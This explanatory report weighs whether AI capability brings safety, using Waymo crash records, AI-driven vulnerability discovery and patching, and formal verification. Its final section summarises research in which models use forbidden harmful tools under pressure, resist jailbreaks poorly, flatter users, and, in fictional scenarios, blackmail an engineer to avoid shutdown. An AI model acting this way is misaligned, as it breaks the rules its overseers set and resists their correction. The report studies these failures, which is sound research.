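Even if each mile is safer, convenient robotaxis could lead people to travel more by car. Waymo considers a net increase in crashes unrealistic because total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent. The threshold depends on what the new trips replace. With an injury rate 82 percent lower, about five and a half robotaxi miles carry the risk of one human-driven mile. Replacing a private car trip with a robotaxi therefore almost certainly reduces harm, while replacing a train journey probably adds some.

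### A child in Santa Monica and the school buses

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo self-driving car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) reports that Waymo responded by citing a peer-reviewed model in which a human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

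That answer is about reflexes, but the regulator also wants to know about judgement. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the investigation, NHTSA officials ask whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the hour and the children nearby. A careful parent might have been driving at 10 miles per hour before any child appeared, and a model that starts from the same situation does not test for this.

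The school-bus failures are worse for Waymo, although its recall filing reported no collisions. Its cars would slow or stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools recorded six more. Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. A year later NHTSA began examining whether the software had solved the problem, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

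Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed software update could have caused the problem. Waymo did not address this directly, but its head of safety research, Trent Victor, told Zipper that every major update undergoes rigorous testing and a readiness review. If Cummings is right, an update meant to improve the cars made them worse in one respect, and Waymo's testing missed it.

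Waymo's crash rates do not include these violations. Because the cars share their software, such flaws can also affect the whole fleet. Daniel Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at once and blocked major intersections.

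### What produced the gain

Waymo's record is strong evidence that an AI driver can be safer than the people it replaces, but much weaker evidence that each new version is safer than the last. In the first large comparison, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the 7.1 million miles driven by October 2023. The rate for all miles through June 2026 is 0.67. The early rate reflects only about three crashes, and Waymo has since moved into harder settings such as airports, so its software may well have improved despite the higher rate. The published totals cannot show whether it has, because Waymo pools all its software versions to have enough miles for its statistics. Koopman would rather companies "reset the odometer" after each major update.

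Better technology must still explain a good part of the advantage over people. Alcohol, fatigue and phones do not impair the software, and the gains are largest where attention matters most, at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. A rough check is to compare Waymo with Cruise, a rival that General Motors has since closed. Cruise did the same job in San Francisco under the same federal reporting rules, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that its driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison is tentative because each company had driven a million miles or less, but it suggests that a narrow task and a duty to report are not enough to make a car safe.

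The effect of gradual deployment on safety is harder to isolate, because no company has released the same technology everywhere at once. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. This pace kept mileage low while the flaws were least known. Staff can remotely advise a car when its software can't interpret a situation, and each software release must meet set criteria before it is used to carry passengers. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

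Mandatory reporting lets outsiders find faults and check a company's claims, although it does not itself improve how a car drives. NHTSA opened the Santa Monica investigation because of a report that Waymo had to file. The rules have a large gap, however, because companies do not have to disclose their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily but others do not, so the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

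All of this was possible because the task is bounded. A taxi has to carry people between two points without hitting anything, everyone agrees on what a crash is, and miles measure how much driving took place. Other road users mostly want to avoid a collision too. A general-purpose AI model has none of these advantages. It may write a legal brief, advise a patient and edit a company's software within the same hour, and some of its users try to make it do harm. No unit measures its work as a whole the way miles measure driving, and no human benchmark covers all of it. The public records of its failures are also much poorer than the federal crash files.

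Developers of a general-purpose AI model can still release it gradually, as OpenAI says it does, but adding a group of users is a less controlled step than adding a city to a driverless car service, because those users can set the model almost any task. Developers can also measure the model one job at a time. An insurer that uses it to process claims can count the errors per thousand and compare that rate with its clerks', but a hospital can't use the result to judge whether the same model is safe to use with patients.

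## Software security, where the same advance helps attackers and defenders

Software faces a harder test than robotaxis do, because some people deliberately try to make it fail, while other road users try to avoid a collision. Almost every program contains mistakes, and some are *vulnerabilities*, which an intruder could use to steal data, take over a machine or shut down a service. AI has become good at finding vulnerabilities, and it works equally well for people who want to repair a program and those who want to rob its users.

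The *offence–defence balance* refers to whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, given the resources each needs. Defenders have to close every usable flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one good repair protects every customer who installs it.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a flaw is only the first step towards protecting users from it. Somebody then has to check that it is real and judge how serious it is, a step called *triage*. The finder reports the flaw privately to the program's *maintainers*, who in open-source software are often volunteers. They write a fix, called a patch, and make sure it breaks nothing else. Finally, everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. By convention, finders publish the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after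 a patch appears if one comes sooner. This gives users time to update before attackers can read about the flaw.

AI can greatly speed up the search for software flaws, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. The later steps depend more on people. A maintainer has to decide whether a change is acceptable, and a hospital has to find a safe time to restart its machines.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose attackers will find a certain flaw A days from now, defenders will find it D days from now, and defenders then need R days to repair it and get the repair installed. Attackers can use the flaw for

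days of exposure = D + R − A

or for no time at all if the result is negative. If both sides need 200 days to find the flaw and the repair takes 60, users are exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the search to two days for both sides, users are still exposed for 60 days. They may even be worse off overall, since both sides now find more flaws in a year. But if defenders get the AI 60 days before attackers do, the exposure falls to zero.

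Repair time can also grow when reports arrive faster than a team can fix the flaws. A team that can fix 10 flaws a month and receives reports of 40 falls behind by 30 every month. After six months it has 180 flaws waiting, and if the team fixes them in order, the next one reported will wait 18 months.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it believed could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

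Anthropic withheld the model from the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to repair important software before models with similar skills spread to people who might misuse them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from a policy institute, calls the project a differential access programme, meaning that some users get a capability before others. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began extending it to about 150 more organisations. Since October, qualified security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, with fewer of the filters that block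 risky requests.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the model's abilities. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considering the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them. The model's combined score on about 15 tests, most of them about exploitation, was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported a step up, particularly in simulated attacks with many stages.

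The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did much better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

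These findings support Anthropic's decision to restrict access, because the clearest gain was in exploitation, the skill an attacker needs to turn a flaw into a break-in. Defenders also benefit from this skill, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. But withholding this model did not stop attackers from searching for flaws, because other models could already find plenty of them.

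### Why repairs fell behind

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in its update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress had once depended on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, report and patch them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them.

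Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count for open-source software. These are its figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

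The largest drop-off happens before maintainers are told about candidate vulnerabilities. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates, and the backlog was growing. When Anthropic published *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) on 8 October, it had just over 29,000 candidates, about 6,000 of them reviewed. Less than a month later, it had almost 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews.

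Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Anthropic's overall count of repairs is much higher, at 629. The difference may arise because the ledger tracks individual flaws, and Anthropic withholds most details of each one until its disclosure period ends.

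VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair, because maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found only part of it holds up. He points out that the public count also leaves out any repairs partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. But by Anthropic's own figures, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Many of those reports may have been recent, because more than half of the ledger's entries had appeared since 8 September.

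Anthropic has responded to the backlog with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. Garrity objects that maintainers still have to check the reports themselves. Of the first 34 reports that curl published from the service, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones, and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of reviewed candidates as real, but that figure isn't comparable with curl's because the firms also count flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix. For a volunteer with little time, those are not much better than false alarms. Curl may also be unrepresentative, since earlier audits had left so little to find.

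Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but publicly available model. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). These companies can assign paid engineers to the work and do not have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to do it. When Project Glasswing began, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations to help them cope, far less than it offered in model usage credits.

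AI can write patches too, but it has been less dependable at this than at finding flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models of mid-2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Few patches met this standard. Some fixed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better. But the study shows why a maintainer can't accept an AI's patch just because the tests pass.

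Patching software in a hurry has its own risks. In mid-November 2026, outages struck Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. However, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that this rush can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the agency's outage. Perrow made a similar point about nuclear plants, where measures meant to prevent accidents can also cause them. Skipping tests gives attackers less time to use a flaw, but makes the patch more likely to break a service.

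Attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws, so maintainers do not have to rush every repair. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), which draws on VulnCheck's data, reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, but if the total has more than doubled, the number they exploit has too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

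Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the company overstated the danger. But the number would likely also be low if defenders had found those flaws first and repaired them, so it cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

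Patching removes flaws one at a time and never shows that none are left. *Formal verification* can show that a program has no flaws of some kinds. It uses a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the program has a stated property.

Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space that holds 32 characters. A tester might try names of 5, 20 and 31 characters and see no problem. A proof would show that, on every route to the copying step, the program has already rejected any name longer than 32 characters. This covers all names, including those no tester would think to try. Testers can't try every possible input, since even a one-kilobyte file can have about 10 to the power of 2,466 different contents.

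Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. The one for seL4, a small but essential part of an operating system, took about 20 years of expert labour. Language models suit the work well despite their tendency to make things up. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. People therefore need to trust the checker, which is much simpler, rather than the model that wrote the proof.

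Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs share. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

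*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian open-source news site OpenNET, describes the method. The team automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into precise mathematical statements, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs cover the instructions the chip runs rather than the source code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating that code correctly. They total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

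EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 test programs, each of which starts using a library at a particular place. The proofs guarantee that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of one of its internal checks.

The proofs do not generally show that a library's output is correct. A library for displaying pictures could have such a proof and still show every picture upside down. The proofs also do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, or programs that run several tasks at once. They assume a simplified description of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of chip much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. For one component of Linux that compresses data, the team also proved that the code follows its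 published standard.

Other teams soon removed some of these limits. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a proof covering the behaviour of an entire Linux program on an x86 chip. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals a current key cannot use it to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without changing Signal's code. People still have to trust some 26,000 lines that describe the chip and define "secure".

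Stating the right property to prove is becoming the hard part of formal verification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only the properties that developers chose to state, about the model of the system they chose to build. If developers forget to state that a bank transfer should happen only once, they can prove that the software meets their description and customers may still pay twice. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but for the same reason gains little confidence from merely hearing that somebody has verified a system.

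One programmer had Claude search a verified file-compression program for bugs overnight. He wrote on kirancodes.me that he first removed the proofs and documentation, in case Claude would give up if it knew the code was supposed to be flawless. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results, in which 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. Claude found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in the supporting software the program needs to run.

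Formal verification is nevertheless the clearest case so far of AI making other systems more resilient. It makes a library robust against every input the proof covers, even if an attacker later gets a much better model. It also spares maintainers some emergency repairs, leaving them more time for failures elsewhere. A finished proof is of little use to an attacker, but a failed attempt can help one because it may reveal a bug, as it did hundreds of times in Anthropic's project. Defenders therefore still benefit from attempting the proof first.

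They also need to choose where to begin. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor suggests widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as a lower-risk investment, if someone has concrete plans to adopt the verified code. Larger programs will need other protection in the meantime.

### When defenders gain more

Defenders benefit from learning of a flaw early if they can fix it and get users to install the fix before attackers find it. A browser maker with its own engineers and automatic updates has a good chance of doing this with a few months' notice. The same notice may help little with a flaw in a volunteer's software library used in millions of cheap cameras, because many owners will never install an update.

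Restricted access can provide that notice, but only until attackers get a comparable model. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that public models trail the best by a few months at most, which suggests that the period is short. Restricting access also leaves some defenders without the model. A small hospital, for example, has to wait for its suppliers to find and repair the flaws in its equipment. Opening the programme to more organisations would help the hospital, but each new user is another opportunity for theft or misuse. Extending access therefore makes the most sense for organisations that maintain software many others depend on and have the staff to act on what they find.

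In most of the 2026 evidence, the weak point is the capacity to fix flaws. When maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, a better tool for finding flaws mainly adds to the queue. Money for triage, testing and easier updates would probably protect users more. Tools that raise fewer false alarms also help, as does ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to use them. Ranking is getting harder, though, because Mythos Preview can combine several minor flaws into a serious one, according to companies that tested it.

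Defenders have their greatest advantage before they release a program. They can search it for flaws, repair it and prove some of its properties while attackers cannot yet exploit it, so even a slow repair puts no users at risk. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually, but warns of a dangerous period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The danger is greatest for software already in use, especially where nobody has the time or money to maintain it.

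## Whether more capable language models behave more safely

Jensen Huang's claim that developers put added capability into accuracy is about AI models themselves, not the software they help repair. Researchers can test it by scoring many language models on capability and safety and checking whether the two scores rise together. The result depends heavily on the safety test. More capable models repeat fewer misconceptions and do better on tests of ethical knowledge, but they aren't reliably better at resisting manipulation or obeying a rule that stops them from finishing a task.

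### Ranking models by capability and by safety

The broadest comparison comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They first put the tests on the same scale, so that a result of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weights that make the weighted total differ as much as possible from model to model:

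capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. Models that are good at one of these tests tend to be good at the others, so a single total works well, capturing about 71 percent of the variation across all 12. For example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion scored 4.58.

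Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agree:

correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 on safety. The ranks of two models differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

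For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. The capability tests correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety test that correlates as strongly with capability may be little more than another capability test. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.4 as low.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

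These are some of their results for chat models. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Drawing correct inferences from texts that fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
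| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests designed to get past safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
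| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study rose strongly with capability. Training a model with more computing power also tended to raise these scores, and the correlation between training compute and TruthfulQA scores was 0.83.

Some of the negative results are more informative than others. WMDP is a knowledge test with the score reversed, so a model that knows more biology is almost bound to do worse. It measures what a model could tell a user, which may differ from what the model actually tells them. The sycophancy result is more surprising, because nothing in the test requires a knowledgeable model to flatter people. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation in base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants, so that training can't be the whole explanation.

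The jailbreak results are weaker evidence. With only 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily be chance, and two of the three correlations fall in that range. A weak model may also look safe because it can't carry out a harmful request. Still, these results make a strong positive correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance unlikely.

### When a safety test measures capability

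*Safetywashing* takes its name from the practice of presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. The clearest example in the study concerns calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70 percent sure turns out to be right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the score is in essence:

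Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy, and shrinks as p approaches 1. Suppose one model assigns 60 percent confidence to each answer and is right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second, overconfident model assigns 99 percent confidence to each answer and is right 90 percent of the time. It scores 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second model does better on a measure of calibration despite being worse calibrated.

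The same thing happens with real models. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error alone. Chat models also had calibration errors 11.5 percent larger, on average, than base models. A company could therefore report better Brier scores for each new model when its models have only become more accurate.

One half of BBQ, a test of social bias, has the same problem. In that half, the passage gives the answer and the model only has to read it, and scores have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. In the other half, the passage does not contain enough information to answer the question, so a model that picks a person is probably relying on a stereotype. Scores on that half have a correlation of −0.37 with capability. BBQ includes the half with answers for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say Google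 DeepMind has presented results from it as evidence of safety.

But a high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is useless. Some safety properties may really improve with capability, and a patient who asks about a drug is better off if the model has fewer misconceptions about it, whatever researchers call the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers leave such problems to general progress and work on the ones that will persist.

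One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether a capable system with bad aims would also score high. It would score high on ETHICS, since a dishonest person can recognise a dishonest act as well as anyone. ETHICS measures moral knowledge, whereas the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests measure behaviour. Ren and colleagues also draw this distinction, but warn against relying on it without measuring each new test.

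All these correlations come from one set of models from 2024 or earlier. The models differ in developer, age and safety training as well as capability, so the correlations can't show the effect of capability alone.

### Breaking rules under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour more directly. It gave models simulated tools to see what they would do with dangerous abilities, whether or not they already had them. In every scenario, the model can complete its task with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or gathering resources without permission.

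The safe tool always returns an error message, along with an explanation that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing urgency from increasingly senior people. These might mention a closer deadline, a larger financial loss or the model's own replacement. Combining 979 scenarios with six types of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. A model's propensity score is the percentage of tasks in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point.

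On average, the 12 models used it in 19 percent of tasks without pressure and 47 percent with it. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
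| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" over 99 percent of the time. Yet many models used it, and most used it much more often when it had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same. Greater moral knowledge, of the kind ETHICS measures, would therefore not have fixed the problem.

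To compare safety with general quality, Sehwag and colleagues used ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety was about 0.10, and they concluded that the two are largely separate. Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so the true relationship could be moderately positive or negative. The choice of rating also illustrates the confusion that Ren and colleagues criticized. They had examined the same website's ratings as a test of alignment and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability.

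Highly capable models can behave very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and had the worst propensity score, at 79.0 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 also had a high rating but scored 12.2 percent. The developer seems to matter more than capability, since the four OpenAI models averaged 26 percent and the three Google models 75 percent. OpenAI's newer reasoning models did better than GPT-4o, which scored 46.1 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash.

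A model can finish the job in this test only by breaking the rule, but real work usually offers a legitimate alternative, such as asking a colleague for help. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often models misbehave in use. They are more useful for comparing models and for showing how much a test without pressure can miss. Without pressure, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.

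### Model size and resistance to attack

Comparing large and small models from the same family is the clearest way to separate the effect of size from other differences. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) did this for two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple judgements, such as whether an email was spam, and the researchers counted how often a hostile change to the input turned a right answer into a wrong one.

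Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But in detecting spam, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size seemed to make no difference.

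The pattern was more consistent in models with safety training. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models that had learned to refuse harmful requests, and each larger model resisted attacks better than the smaller ones. They think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. Further experiments support that explanation. When the researchers trained models on examples of successful attacks, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from over 90 percent to under 20 percent within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power overall. They also resisted slightly altered attacks better, but no model reliably resisted very different ones.

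Attackers can spend more as well. For each size of model, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time. The relationship has roughly this form:

attacker's cost = k × (defender's spending on training)ˢ

In the spam experiment, s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled this spending would raise the attacker's cost by only 41 percent, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would gain ground. But larger models had a higher k, which narrowed the attackers' advantage. If that trend continued, a large enough model would cost more to attack than to defend.

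Frontier models are far larger than these, so this is a long extrapolation. A later study, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), also found a weakness in it. The study measured how much computing power different attacks needed to succeed against Qwen2.5 chat models with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters. The largest model had strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computing power, but it was nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to one that needs little. That protection does little good while attackers can still use the less demanding attacks.

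Developers can also use computing power to let a model reason longer when it answers a question. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI suggesting that this can reliably improve robustness. If that is right, the finding supports part of what Huang said about models that check their work.

### What deliberate training adds

Comparisons between finished models can't fully separate the effects of capability from those of safety training, because more capable models have often had more safety training too. An experiment can separate them by starting with one model and changing only the safety training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a series of such experiments at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to fix a failure in the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, models with a strong goal sometimes acted unethically to achieve it, for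 example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down.

They attribute this to safety training that had not kept up with the models' abilities. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations, with almost no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. This had been enough while people mainly used the models to chat. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this in one scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when they gave the AI a name other than Claude.

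Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Another set of examples showed the AI giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This set worked just as well, though it was very different from the test and had only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

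Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test itself and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. A model that does well on a familiar test can therefore still misbehave in other situations.

These experiments show that one model can behave very differently depending on its safety training, without becoming more capable. Greater capability didn't improve behaviour by itself. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their training examples instead of the more powerful Claude Opus 4, because Opus was more prone to the failure they were trying to remove.

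It is less clear how far such training carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, prepared for another Anthropic team in December, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested a method similar to one of Anthropic's, training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its later training. OpenAI reported that the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

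Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. OpenAI's result may have differed because its later training was in reasoning, whereas the later training in their experiments rewarded harmless behaviour, which would tend to reinforce the documents. Anthropic has also used its methods in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but it made other changes at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models grow.

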